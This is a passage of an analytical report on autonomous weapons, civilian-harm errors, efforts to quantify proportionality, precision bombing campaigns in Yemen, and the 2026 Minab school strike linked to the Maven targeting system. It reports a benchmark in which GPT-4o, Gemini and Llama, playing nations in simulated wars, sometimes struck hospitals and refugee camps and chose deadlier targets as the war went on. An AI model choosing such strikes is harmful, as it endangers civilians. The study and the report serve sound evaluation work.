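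These findings support different conclusions. The missing antenna and the radio silence suggest that nobody was steering by radio, but a drone flying to stored coordinates would be silent too. The terrain images show that the computer could navigate, but navigation alone does not make a weapon autonomous. The code is the only direct evidence that the software selected targets, and the public has only the Ukrainian officials' description of it. Outlook India (2026) notes that Russia has not publicly confirmed their account.

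Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the computers in two recovered drones were its own. Those drones had failed to explode, and Meduza points out that the Times report does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed three people. But even before the attack, Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, had described a Molniya with a camera and a computer but no antenna, according to Digi24's *O dronă rusă de tip „Molniya”, utilizată în atacul asupra Ucrainei*. He said Russia and Ukraine were both in the early stages of testing automatic target selection in combat.

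Even if the investigators are right, the strike shows very little about how well the software recognises objects. The drone hit a wall on its way in, so it may have found a propane tank and failed to steer round the building, or it may never have found one. No one has published how many of these drones reached the kind of object they were looking for.

Local air-defence officials told Kramer that Russia had aimed its test drones at petrol pumps, propane tanks and military recruitment centres. The strike therefore does not show software mistaking a civilian object for a military one either. A petrol station can become a military objective if it supplies an army, but the published accounts do not suggest that this one did. If the software had worked perfectly, it would have hit the propane and might have killed more people. A governor would have prevented the attack only if Russian operators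 had loaded a rule against it.

Russia could also dispute that this was an autonomous attack in the sense that governments discussed in September, because its operators chose the station and the software chose only which part of it to hit. A clearer example may come from Ukraine's own forces. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) describes an unconfirmed claim that in about mid-2024, near the town of Chasiv Yar, they tested drones that killed Russian soldiers without human oversight once in "Terminator mode".

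### How often people get it wrong

Software need not be perfect to be an improvement, because people misidentify civilians too. The largest body of evidence comes from CNA, the American research organisation, where Larry Lewis and his colleagues have studied more than 2,000 real cases of civilian harm from two decades of military operations. In CNA's *Emerging Technologies and Civilian Harm Mitigation*, they identify 12 pathways to such harm and find that every case involved at least one of them. A later summary by CNA (2024) groups the failures into four types:

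- breakdowns in communication and command;
- a poor understanding of the civilian surroundings;
- cognitive bias and false assumptions;
- failure to look for ways of reducing the harm.

Misidentification is only part of the problem. *Mistakes in War* (2024), a legal study of American counterterrorism strikes, also covers civilians whom nobody detected, secondary explosions, and people who entered the target area after the weapon was launched. A perfect classifier could not have helped with the explosions, and could have helped the people who entered late only if the weapon could still turn away.

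CNA's cases are good evidence of why people make mistakes, but they can't be used to calculate an error rate. The researchers began with incidents in which civilians were harmed, so their collection leaves out the occasions when a soldier recognised a farmer as a farmer and held his fire. A total of 2,000 mistakes would be a terrible record if soldiers had made 20,000 decisions, but it would be very hard for software to improve on if they had made 20 million.

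Researchers can measure an error rate by experiment, but only for the situations they stage. The Australian trainee officers got about a fifth of their decisions wrong on clear footage without labels, but the researchers had chosen ambiguous scenes, so soldiers may do much better or worse in real encounters. The most direct comparison would be to give military analysts and targeting software the same footage of people whose status was known, but nobody appears to have done this. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* argues that a fair test should compare people using autonomous weapons with people using ordinary ones, because a commander's choice of when to use an autonomous weapon affects the result.

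CNA itself proposes having the software look for civilians. Lewis and Ilachinski (2022), in *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, suggest four kinds of alert as a starting point. The first would warn a crew concentrating on its target that somebody else has entered the area. The second would compare the latest pictures with those used for the damage estimate and point out changes, such as an extra car beside the house. The third would detect that the vehicle under surveillance is no longer the one the crew began following. The fourth would look for protected symbols, as Galliott and Scholz proposed.

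Errors matter much less when a classifier warns a crew about civilians than when it chooses whom to attack. The classifier from the town example recognises 931 of the 980 civilians and misses 49. If it only gives warnings, a false alarm usually means the crew looks again, and a missed civilian is no worse off than before, provided the crew has not come to rely on the alerts. If it chooses whom to attack, it may kill the 49 civilians it mistakes for targets.

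The American drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021 shows where an alert might have helped. Analysts had followed a white Toyota for hours, believing that its driver was preparing a bomb. He was an aid worker, and the missile killed him and nine other civilians, seven of them children. According to *Benchmarks for Reducing Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict* (Margulies, 2023), the Air Force inspector general found that a lack of high-resolution video played a role. The inspector general also said that the footage showed a child in the area two minutes before the launch, though a viewer could easily have missed it.

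Lewis and Ilachinski examined the Kabul strike and concluded that their proposals could have addressed some of its causes. An alert about the child would have given the crew a reason to stop, but only if the software could find a small figure in poor aerial video, the task on which the off-the-shelf detectors did worst. The alert would not have corrected the belief that the driver was a bomber. Lewis and Ilachinski also wrote in 2022 that they did not see armies trying to acquire equipment to protect civilians, and that armies had bought guided weapons to hit their targets more effectively.

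## Can proportionality be put into numbers?

Even a weapon that identified every target correctly would need a limit on how many civilians it may kill in an attack. Arkin's prototype used made-up limits. Nobody can calculate real ones, because civilian deaths and military advantage have no common unit. A designer could instead ask people who know the law and practice of war what the limits should be, and see whether they give similar answers.

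### The headquarters and the air base

In *Unreliable Protection*, De Wijze, Statman and colleagues (2020) put the question to 289 academics from 11 countries who had published on the law or ethics of war, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 ordinary Americans. An earlier Hebrew report by three of the team, *Difficulty of Determining if Collateral Harm to Civilians in Wartime is Proportionate* (Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Mandel, 2019), prints the survey scenarios in full.

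Country B has invaded country A without justification, and after two weeks both sides have lost many soldiers and civilians. In one scenario, A has a chance to bomb B's general staff headquarters, which would considerably damage B's ability to run the war. In the other, the target is a fairly small air base, and B has two more. Both targets are next to densely populated areas. A can't gain the same advantage in a less harmful way, and the chance will probably be gone tomorrow.

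Each participant read both scenarios. Those who accepted the target as legitimate could say that the attack was permissible only if it killed no civilians, that it was permissible at almost any cost in civilian lives, or that it was permissible up to a number of deaths, which they then gave. They could also say that they had no reasoned answer. The laypeople split fairly evenly between the first three options, while the academics and officers mostly avoided the two extremes. These are the numbers people gave:

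| | Headquarters: median | Headquarters: middle half of answers | Air base: median | Air base: middle half of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academics | 125 | 50 to 500 | 50 | 15 to 100 |
| Officers | 50 | 30 to 200 | 50 | 20 to 100 |
| Laypeople | 47.5 | 10 to 100 | 40 | 12 to 100 |

The team tested the answers for agreement, for sensitivity to relevant facts and for resistance to bias. All three groups failed the agreement test. Even within the middle half of the academics' answers, the highest limit for the headquarters was ten times the lowest. A few very large answers raised the officers' average for the headquarters to 11,448, so the medians are a better guide. If a designer took the limit from the median academic, the software would permit an attack on the headquarters expected to kill 100 civilians, but it would block the same attack if the limit came from the median officer.

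American academics and officers allowed more deaths than the others and agreed less among themselves. An academic's field and an officer's combat experience made no real difference. The team divided the range of the middle half of each group's answers by the group's median and treated a result of 1 as the most disagreement it could accept. Non-American academics came closest to that limit, scoring 1.15 on the headquarters, while American officers scored 5.43 on the same target.

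In the test of sensitivity, the academics and officers tended to allow more deaths for the headquarters than for the air base, as the proportionality rule implies they should, while the laypeople showed no clear difference. The test compared each person's two answers, so it could show a difference among the officers even though their median was 50 for both targets.

To test for bias, the team varied three details that should not matter: which target came first, whether the attack was in the past or the future, and whether the text mentioned an estimate of 30 deaths. Statman and colleagues concluded that such details swayed academics and laypeople but found no sign that they swayed officers. The evidence for this contrast is thin, because none of the effects in the report's appendix reaches the usual 5 per cent level of statistical significance. The officers may be no more resistant than the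 academics or laypeople.

The disagreement is much better established, though the table includes fewer people than the sample sizes suggest. Only 66 academics and 99 officers gave a number for the headquarters. The table also leaves out everyone who would accept no deaths or almost any number, which makes the groups look more united than they were.

A harder problem is that the scenarios never specified how much military advantage an attack would bring. Mordechai Kremnitzer, an Israeli jurist who wrote a response for the 2019 report, thought part of the spread came from different estimates of that advantage. Suppose two officers would each accept ten civilian deaths for every day an attack shortens the war. If one expects the loss of the headquarters to shorten it by two days and the other by 20, their limits will be 20 and 200 deaths, even though they value civilian lives the same way. The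 experiment can't separate this disagreement, which better intelligence might reduce, from disagreement about the value of lives.

### Hawks and doves

In an earlier study, *Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine*, Sulitzeanu-Kenan, Kremnitzer and Alon (2016) asked 331 Israeli legal experts to judge a plan to kill suspected terrorists in Gaza, without asking them for a number. About half of the experts were studying for a master's degree in law. Each expert read one of 16 versions, which combined four goals with four levels of risk to other people's rights.

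The experts were 20 percentage points more likely to call the plan proportionate when its purpose was to prevent an attack rather than punish one. They were about 24 points more likely to do so when the target's car was outside the city, where fewer bystanders were at risk. But they were no more willing to approve the plan when the attack it would prevent was more severe, even though severity is central to how much the plan would achieve.

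Political views made a larger difference than any of these facts. Hawks judged the plan proportionate 91 per cent of the time, people in the centre 78 per cent and doves 52 per cent. This is a correlation, since nobody can assign political views at random, but the gap is very large for people with the same legal training.

Changes in the facts affected hawks and doves about equally. The two groups seem to have started from different positions and moved in the same direction. Two designers could therefore agree that a city street is worse than an open road and that prevention counts for more than revenge, but still put different limits into their software.

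In a more structured test, the researchers also asked whether the goal was worthy, whether the plan would achieve it, and whether it was the least harmful practical way to do so. Requiring a yes to every question cut approval from about three-quarters to roughly half, but did not narrow the gap between hawks and doves. PsyPost's *Political ideology shapes views on acceptable civilian casualties in war* (2026) describes newer experiments in which Israelis and Americans gave the highest civilian toll they would accept, and their answers again varied with their politics.

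### A rule without a number

The team behind the 2020 experiment had hoped that experts would supply the missing exchange rate between military value and civilian lives. "Nobody can actually say what this number should be, this coefficient," Sulitzeanu-Kenan said in the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*. A philosophical article, *In Bello Proportionality* (2022), argues that such wide disagreement casts serious doubt on whether experts can give practical guidance. It suggests using virtue ethics, which starts from the character of the person deciding instead of from a rule or a calculation. This approach may help a commander, but it gives a programmer very little that can be written into software.

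In the 2019 report, Amichai Cohen, an Israeli specialist in international law, concludes instead that the proportionality rule is deliberately vague. He thinks it protects civilians mainly by making commanders take precautions before an attack and investigate afterwards. He points out that international courts have convicted very few people under the rule, and only where the attacker had also failed to take precautions.

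Software could check whether some of these duties had been met without using a casualty limit. For example, it could block a weapon's release if nobody had looked at the target within the past hour. But such checks would cover only part of the rule. A commander might take every precaution, learn that an attack on a minor target would still kill 40 people, and order it anyway. The Protocol forbids that attack, but a governor that checked only the precautions would allow it.

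### One command post, two tables

A designer who wants a number has to choose what it depends on as well as how large it is. Suppose an enemy brigade has its command post in the basement of a town's old post office. Planners expect an attack to kill nine civilians. The brigade has a reserve command post, which would take over within six hours.

One army sets its limits by the type of target. Another sets them by how long the enemy would lose whatever the target provides.

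| Type of target | Most civilian deaths allowed | Time the enemy loses the function | Most civilian deaths allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command post | 15 | More than a week | 20 |
| Fuel or ammunition depot | 8 | One to seven days | 8 |
| Repair workshop | 3 | Less than a day | 3 |

The first army's limit for a command post is 15, so its governor permits the attack. The enemy would lose its command for only six hours, so the second army's limit is three and its governor blocks the same attack.

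Both tables are defensible. The first relies on something staff can establish before a mission, and an eager commander can't easily exaggerate it. The second is closer to the Protocol's words about "concrete and direct" military advantage, but it depends on a forecast that may be wrong.

Neither table is stricter in every case. If the target were the brigade's only workshop for repairing bridging vehicles, and the enemy needed three weeks to replace it, the first army would block an attack expected to kill nine civilians and the second would permit it.

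### Language models as commanders

A language model trained on a vast amount of human writing could make the judgement itself, without the table. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested how OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1 chose targets.

In each simulation, six copies of one model played six invented nations in a 14-turn air war. On each turn, a copy chose three actions from a list of 30. Fifteen were peaceful or otherwise involved no strike. The other 15 were strikes, five each on military targets, "dual-use" targets such as bridges and power stations, and civilian targets such as hospitals and refugee camps. Drinkall ran 30 simulations with each model, with the war set in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe or the Middle East.

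| | Llama 3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulations with at least one strike on a civilian target | About two-thirds | About one-third | About one-sixth |
| Average strikes on civilian targets per simulation | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| Average strikes on dual-use targets per simulation | 17.43 | 16.83 | 14.77 |

Any strike on a hospital or a refugee camp is alarming, but the models chose civilian targets far less often than random choice would. Each simulation has 252 choices (six nations each taking three actions a turn for 14 turns), and about 42 of them would be strikes on civilian targets if made at random. The test had enough runs to show that Llama and Gemini differ in their number of civilian strikes, but not enough to show reliably that GPT-4o falls between them.

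Drinkall also gave each dual-use and civilian target a fixed death toll, averaged from three real attacks. A bridge counted as 5 deaths, a railway station as 30 and a hospital as 210. The average toll per strike on these targets rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. Since each target's toll was fixed, the models must have chosen deadlier kinds of target more often in the later turns. Someone relying on such a model for advice would get different answers to similar questions on the first day and the tenth.

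The benchmark is more informative about distinction than about proportionality. Bombing a refugee camp is unlawful whatever it achieves, so it requires no weighing of civilian harm against military advantage. Strikes on the bridges and power stations do require that weighing, but the scoring recorded only the deaths. Strikes on military targets were assigned no death toll, so a model could bomb an air base beside a housing estate without affecting its score. Drinkall acknowledges that filling half the list with strikes may have made the models more aggressive, and that the tolls are useful only for comparing the models.

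All three models are now well behind the best available, and nobody appears to have published a rerun on newer ones. The numbers are therefore poor evidence of what a current model would do. The design is still useful, because anyone could repeat it with current models, a shorter list of strikes and a stated military value for each target.

### ASIMOV

The American military has paid for a broader attempt at measurement through ASIMOV, a programme run by DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency. DARPA's *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values* explains that the programme is meant to let weapons testers measure how ethically difficult a military scenario is and how well an autonomous system can behave in it. Contractors were to build simulators that generate many versions of a scenario, from easy to hard. DARPA (2024) reports that it awarded seven contracts, each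 for a different approach.

No finished benchmark appears to be public, but one team has described its method. *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, an undated paper by Arkin, Wagner and colleagues, proposes scoring a weapon for a particular use against each of five Pentagon principles for responsible AI. A score of 0 means the use is illegal, and 1 means it meets the legal minimum, as defined by a military lawyer. Higher numbers show the percentage improvement over that minimum. Letters record anything beyond what the law requires, such as an A for a system that deliberately accepts disadvantages to reduce civilian harm.

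The scores would depend on how difficult the mission is, what the designers' documents and tests show the weapon can do, and how it behaves in simulation. The paper uses the convoy near the hospital from the 2009 demonstration as its example and reports no test results.

Such a score could usefully show whether a weapon keeps to a limit, but not whether the limit is right, because the lawyer who defines the legal minimum has already decided that. The Israeli experts suggest that a hawk and a dove might define that minimum quite differently.

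Arkin and colleagues also describe proportionality as using no more force than the military objective requires, which differs from the Protocol's rule. If the smallest bomb that can destroy a minor target would still kill 30 people next door, using it would fit their description, but the civilian harm may be excessive under the Protocol.

### Nothing to copy, or a reason for a rule

Critics of governors can conclude from the experiments that, although software can learn to recognise tanks from agreed examples, it has no correct answer to learn if experts' answers on civilian deaths differ by a factor of ten. An average of those answers would mostly depend on who was asked, and a panel of Americans would produce a higher limit than a panel of Israelis.

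A fixed rule also repeats the same mistake in every weapon that uses it. If a governor's limit is too high, all of those weapons will permit excessive attacks until somebody lowers it, whereas if human commanders set their limits differently, some will be too permissive and others too cautious. An enemy who learned the limit could also house enough families beside a headquarters to exceed it, although using civilians as shields is illegal.

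The disagreement can also be an argument for a common limit. If officers' limits vary this much, a family beside a headquarters may survive or die depending on who is on duty that night. A common limit would at least treat like cases alike. Commanders could also set it in advance, in calm conditions, which matters because soldiers usually become more permissive when they feel threatened, as Statman and Sulitzeanu-Kenan note.

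Unaided judgement has other weaknesses. Quist's *The Problem with Proportionality in War* describes an argument by Amichai Cohen and the psychologist Paul Slovic that gut feeling can cut short the weighing the law requires. One bias they discuss is psychic numbing, in which people's concern does not keep pace with the number of victims. A table avoids this bias because it gives the fortieth death the same weight as the first.

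But consistency does not by itself save lives. Suppose three officers share the duty equally, and their limits for a headquarters are 30, 50 and 200 civilian deaths, the values that divide the officers' answers into quarters. The army considers 30 attacks, each expected to kill 100 civilians. Only the third officer would approve any, so ten attacks go ahead and about 1,000 civilians die. Giving all three officers the same limit would make their decisions consistent, but a limit of 50 would stop all 30 attacks, while a limit of 200 would allow them all, and about 3,000 civilians would die.

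The better argument for a rule is therefore that it can be published. Lawyers, legislators and the people who live near the targets can argue about a published limit of 200, but not about a number known only to one officer. This benefit is lost if the army keeps its table secret. A language model would not provide it either, because its limit is not written down and, on Drinkall's evidence, may drift during a war.

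A governor could also block only attacks with expected civilian harm so high that nearly all experts would call it excessive, and leave the rest to a commander and a lawyer. Statman and colleagues found that experts agree when the civilian harm is very small or enormous compared with the military value. This approach resembles the narrow veto that Galliott and Scholz proposed. It would stop few attacks, because most expected tolls would be lower, but designers would not have to settle a question on which experts are so far apart.

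### Evidence that could settle it

The most useful next experiment would repeat the headquarters scenario but specify the military advantage, for example as a two-day delay to an enemy offensive that would otherwise kill about 300 soldiers. If the academics' answers then fell within a factor of two, most of the original disagreement was about forecasts, and software would have a fairly consistent judgment to copy. If they still differed by a factor of ten, the disagreement is about what lives are worth, and more data would not resolve it.

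Experts in these studies also answered alone, whereas staff officers and lawyers often decide together. Researchers could give separate panels the same files on real strikes and ask them to approve or reject each strike. Panels might agree on most files even if their members would name very different limits, because many real strikes may fall well below everyone's limit. Kremnitzer suggests holding mock trials to build a body of precedents. If new panels agreed more closely after reading 50 such rulings, that would be good evidence that people can learn a common standard, and perhaps that software can too.

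The case for consistency needs a different test, in which half of a group of targeting teams work under a published limit and half work without one, all on the same simulated targets. If the teams with the limit approved fewer attacks that independent panels had judged excessive, without rejecting many more that the panels had accepted, the limit would be an improvement. If their casualty estimates began to cluster just below the limit, they would be treating it as an allowance or adjusting their estimates to fit.

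## Do more accurate weapons kill fewer civilians?

A limit on the civilian deaths in each attack puts no limit on the number of attacks. The toll of a whole campaign is the product of two numbers:

total deaths = deaths per strike × number of strikes

Suppose an air force makes 100 strikes and kills two civilians in each, or 200 in total. It then buys better weapons, which halve the deaths per strike to one. If it also triples the number of strikes to 300, it kills 300 civilians, 50% more than before. It would then be true both that each strike had become safer and that the bombing as a whole had become deadlier.

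The larger total doesn't prove that the new weapons made things worse. The extra 200 strikes may have replaced artillery fire that would have killed more people. Or they may have hit targets that the air force would otherwise have left alone, in which case every death they caused was an additional one.

### Fewer bombs, more targets

The evidence for guided weapons is strongest when the target stays the same. Amos Fox, a doctoral researcher, reports in a 2024 article in the RUSI Journal, a British defence periodical, that one tonne of guided munitions in the 1991 Gulf War achieved as much as 12 to 20 tonnes of unguided ones. People living near those targets faced far fewer explosions.

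Some warheads have also shrunk. In 2019, the Irish broadcaster RTÉ described the R9X, a version of the Hellfire missile that carries six large blades instead of explosive. The American military had used it at least six times. A person in a car next to the target could survive the strike. But many guided weapons are still very large. According to The Conversation, a common American guidance kit lands a bomb within 10 to 30 metres of its target, but a 2,000-pound bomb fitted with the kit can kill people several hundred metres away.

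Accuracy also changes which targets a commander will consider. A planner who would never drop an unguided bomb on a militia office between two blocks of flats may approve a small guided one that he expects to kill one neighbour. The guided bomb is much safer for the neighbours than an unguided one, but more dangerous than no attack, which was the alternative. The same reasoning leads commanders to approve more strikes in cities.

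Software can increase the number of strikes much faster. The American military plans many of its attacks with the Maven Smart System, a decision-support system from Palantir that grew out of Project Maven. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* says the system helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, ten times what was possible before. An army that makes ten times as many strikes has to cut civilian deaths per strike by more than 90 per cent to reduce the total. According to Lawfare, the same speed also spreads the effects of bad data.

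An American raid in Syria in 2019 shows how better detection can add a target. The United States had argued in 2018 that software would help commanders notice civilians they might otherwise miss. In *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the British monitoring group Airwars, Namir Shabibi (2026) reports that as special forces attacked the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven's image recognition detected a vehicle that the people watching had missed. The ground commander called in helicopters, which killed two of the men inside and blew off the right arm of a third. The survivor said the men were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press, a claim the American military rejected. If he was telling the truth, nobody correctly identified the people in the vehicle after the software detected it.

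### The precision paradox

Despite the Gulf War figures, Fox doubts that more accurate weapons kill fewer civilians. His "precision paradox" starts from the difference between hitting a target and achieving the purpose of the strike. Suppose a bomb hits the house a sniper was firing from, but he has already left through a tunnel. The attackers have to find him again and bomb another house. Each strike endangers more civilians, and after enough strikes the neighbourhood may be in ruins even though every bomb landed where the crew aimed it. The paradox does not arise if the first strike works.

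In March and April 2003 American forces tried to kill 13 senior Iraqi leaders from the air, but all 13 survived and more than 100 bystanders died. Fox's main example is the battle for Mosul in Iraq, which lasted from October 2016 to July 2017. Islamic State fighters dug tunnels between buildings and moved on after each strike, so the American-led coalition kept bombing new buildings. The fighters also forced civilians into the most dangerous areas as shields. The battle destroyed more than 40,000 homes. Fighting in Raqqa, Syria, destroyed 14 of the city's 24 neighbourhoods within five months.

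Inaccurate bombs would have had the same trouble with the tunnels. If each bomb has a chance *p* of hitting, and each hit has a chance *q* of achieving its purpose, an air force needs on average

1 / (p × q)

bombs to succeed. Suppose only one hit in four gets the sniper. With guided bombs that hit 90 per cent of the time, the air force needs between four and five. With unguided bombs that hit 10 per cent of the time, it needs 40. The tunnels have made both methods four times as destructive, but the guided bombs still do far less damage.

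Fox's argument therefore works against anyone who promises that one bomb will be enough. To show that accurate weapons make things worse, he needs evidence that they change what armies attempt, and he has some from Raqqa. He quotes a RAND study that found the United States had "effectively shifted risk from US military personnel to the civilian population" by sending few ground troops and relying on local allies. More US soldiers on the ground might have checked more buildings before aircraft attacked. They would also have been in more danger, and would have called for air support when they came under fire.

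Some of the destruction in Mosul had little to do with accuracy. When Iraqi troops hesitated to advance, coalition aircraft carried out "morale strikes" on unimportant objects to show the troops that they had support. An air force could make the same choice with any kind of bomb.

Fox concedes that nobody can fight Mosul again with unguided weapons to compare the results, and he calls the paradox a heuristic instead of a law. That concession is hard to reconcile with his claim that guided and unguided bombing cause comparable destruction. He also accepts that accurate weapons have a better record of sparing civilians in counterterrorism than in large battles.

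### Does precision make wars easier to start?

L'Homme and Perez raised the possibility that talk of precision lowers the threshold for using force. Fox, following the scholar Antoine Bousquet, describes how this might happen. Leaders come to believe they can win a war quickly and cheaply by killing the enemy's leadership with a few guided weapons. They also risk fewer of their own soldiers, whose deaths would lose them support at home.

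Kosovo is Fox's best example. Wesley Clark, who commanded NATO's forces, recalled that political sensitivities had ruled out a ground invasion, so the alliance fought almost entirely from the air. Some of its governments might have refused to fight if they had expected every bomb to be as inaccurate as those of the Second World War. Yet most of the munitions NATO used were unguided.

If precision causes a war that would not otherwise have happened, it raises the number of strikes from zero, and no improvement in accuracy can offset that. The new war could still save lives by stopping others from killing, as defenders of the 2011 bombing in Libya argue. Comparing how often countries with and without guided weapons go to war would not settle whether precision makes war more likely, because the countries with the most guided weapons tend to be rich and powerful, with interests in many places,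 and might intervene more often anyway. The claim that precision makes war easier is plausible, but Kosovo alone can't establish it.

### Two campaigns in Yemen

The United States has bombed the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of western Yemen, in two recent campaigns. The first, with Britain as the main US partner, ran from January 2024 to January 2025 in response to Houthi attacks on ships. President Trump ordered the second, which lasted from 15 March to 6 May 2025.

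The Yemen Data Project, which has recorded air raids in the country for a decade, counted 21 civilians killed in the first campaign. In the second, it counted 339 American strikes and at least 238 civilian deaths, including 24 children. It says there were fewer strikes in the whole first campaign.

A much higher figure for the first campaign, 931 strikes, comes from the Houthis. According to the wiki article *US–UK airstrikes on Yemen*, they also recorded 106 deaths. They probably counted strikes differently, perhaps bomb by bomb, and their deaths may include fighters. Dividing one side's deaths by the other side's strikes gives a misleading rate, as the first row shows:

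| Campaign and source | Strikes | Deaths | Deaths per strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| First campaign, Houthi strikes with Yemen Data Project deaths | 931 | 21 | 0.02 |
| First campaign, Houthi figures only | 931 | 106 | 0.11 |
| First campaign, Yemen Data Project only | Fewer than 339 | 21 | More than 0.06 |
| Second campaign, Yemen Data Project only | 339 | 238 | 0.70 |

The mixed figures make a strike in the second campaign look 31 times as deadly as one in the first. On the Yemen Data Project's figures alone, it was at most about 11 times as deadly. A change in the accuracy of American bombs between January and March does not explain an increase that large.

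Much of the change seems to have come from two strikes. On 17 April American forces struck the fuel storage facility at the port of Ras Isa, killing 84 civilians and injuring 150. In a decade of monitoring, the Yemen Data Project had recorded only three air raids that harmed more civilians. The Houthis said another American strike later that month killed 68 people at a prison in Saada that held African detainees, according to a Guardian report that the Yemen Data Project (2025) shared. If the project's total includes all 68, these two strikes account for 152 of its 238 deaths. The other 337 strikes would then have killed 86 people, or about 0.26 each, at most about four times the rate in the first campaign.

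Accuracy did little to protect civilians at the port of Ras Isa. According to the Guardian's *Trump promised peace but brings rapid increase in civilian casualties to Yemen*, US Central Command (Centcom), which runs American operations in the region, said it wanted to destroy the port's ability to accept fuel and did not intend to harm the people of Yemen. But civilians were at the port, so bombing the fuel storage would endanger them however accurate the bomb was. A lawyer would have to ask what military advantage the loss of the fuel offered, and whether attacking at another hour or giving a warning could have achieved it with fewer deaths.

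Target choice may also explain part of the remaining increase. American officials said the first campaign aimed to weaken the Houthis' ability to attack ships, not to kill their leaders. The American military said the second had killed senior missile and drone officials, according to an Al Jazeera report reproduced by ACLED (2025), a conflict monitor. Striking officials can endanger more civilians than striking missile launchers in empty fields, because officials may be at home with their families.

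Nobody has shown that this is the whole explanation. Weeks before Ras Isa, the second campaign had already killed as many civilians within 48 hours as the first had in a year. The Guardian article concludes that the military had relaxed its earlier restraints. That could mean different targets, higher limits on expected deaths, or less checking, and the published figures do not separate these causes.

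Strikes on Yemen in December 2024 also suggest that targets matter a great deal. The Yemen Data Project recorded 13 American and British strikes that month with no civilian casualties, according to *Israeli Airstrikes in Yemen Killed 15 Civilians in December*. At least eight hit military targets. Israel's two rounds of strikes that month killed 15 civilians. The project classified every target that Israel had hit in Yemen since July as civilian.

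If an attacker wants to punish civilians, accuracy helps him do it. Saudi Arabia and its allies carried out 25,054 air raids in Yemen from 2015 to 2022. The Loop's *How precision weapons make civilian suffering the point* reports that more than a third hit civilian sites, including markets, hospitals and waterworks, and argues that hitting them was a strategy. Bales and Mutschler (2025), in *A New Autocratic Way of War?*, suggest that a democracy leading a coalition restrains its partners. They acknowledge that democracies kill many civilians too, but argue that Israel's bombing of Gaza does not contradict their case. The rate can also change sharply within one democracy when its government changes, as it did between the two American campaigns.

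### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran. Airwars (2026) has identified 157 people who died, 123 of them children aged 13 or under. The school had just announced that it was closing because of the war, and many parents were still on their way to collect their children.

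The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible and pointed to outdated target data. The fullest account since then is a Bloomberg investigation in September, which drew on more than two dozen current and former officials. According to NDTV's summary, *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*, the school stood on land that once belonged to a naval unit of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's military. Walls separated it from the base by 2017, and a 2018 satellite image showed a football pitch and playground markings.

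American analysts noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database, which continued to list the site as a military facility. The New York Times reported in June that targeting staff had used seven-year-old images that did not show the school. Yet the older commercial image from 2018 did show the pitch. The staff may have had a different image, or may not have recognised what was in it.

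The site was entered into Maven with many others, and Maven included it among the targets recommended for the first day. People still reviewed it, and Berliner Zeitung's *Palantir-KI Maven* lists intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, target planners, lawyers and commanders among those involved. But they had to reassess and approve more than 1,000 possible targets within days, when similar work had previously taken weeks or months. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had also cut the Pentagon's specialists in preventing civilian harm by about 90 per cent, and Centcom's team from ten people to one. None of these specialists reviewed the site, although the rules did not require them to.

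AI's role is less clear than some headlines suggest. Officials told Bloomberg that some Centcom staff had relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag old or contradictory intelligence, but the officials could not explain why the staff expected this. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. It has since added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. In March, sources quoted in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* had blamed people. The two accounts are compatible, because a person can make a mistake by trusting software to make a check it doesn't make. Critics of on-screen warnings worry about this kind of omission error.

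No public evidence shows that an AI system chose the school independently of the faulty record, or that one misread an image of it. It is also unclear whether anyone asked for a comparison of old and new satellite images, the kind of check that Lewis and Ilachinski proposed automating in 2022. Amnesty International USA noted that the chief executive of Anthropic, whose AI the military had also used, said he did not know whether or how it had helped select targets in Iran.

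Officials have said little and contradicted each other. Trump first suggested that Iran was responsible. Hegseth told *60 Minutes* that the military was still investigating, and added, "we never target civilians", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). In June Trump said, "Mistakes are made. War is nasty", according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids*. In July he said he didn't think anybody would ever be able to say what had happened. Yet an American official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had almost immediate evidence that something had struck the school site.

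A United Nations fact-finding mission concluded in September that there were reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The mission found that American forces had not done everything feasible to verify the target, and said the failure "went beyond negligence". In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that officials planned to withhold the Pentagon's findings until after the elections on 3 November. No report appears to have come out since.

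The missiles flew accurately to a place the planners had misidentified, so a less accurate weapon might have killed fewer children. The speed of the campaign also increased the danger. Suppose a database of 1,000 targets contains one school by mistake. An air force that strikes 100 of them at random has a one in ten chance of hitting the school, while one that strikes all 1,000 is certain to hit it. If the people checking the list also have less time for each target, they are less likely to remove the school before the attack. A veto in the missile's software, of the kind Galliott and Scholz proposed, could have saved the children only if somebody had put the school on its list of protected sites or the missile could recognise a playground.

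### Why the record is hard to read

Armies and independent monitors often disagree about how many civilians have died. The American-led coalition against Islamic State has accepted responsibility for 1,417 civilian deaths in Iraq and Syria, while Airwars estimates at least 8,300. For Mosul alone, Fox cites Pentagon figures of 320 to 1,400 and figures of 10,000 to 11,000 from several non-governmental organisations. He adds that public information is too poor to establish which side killed most of them.

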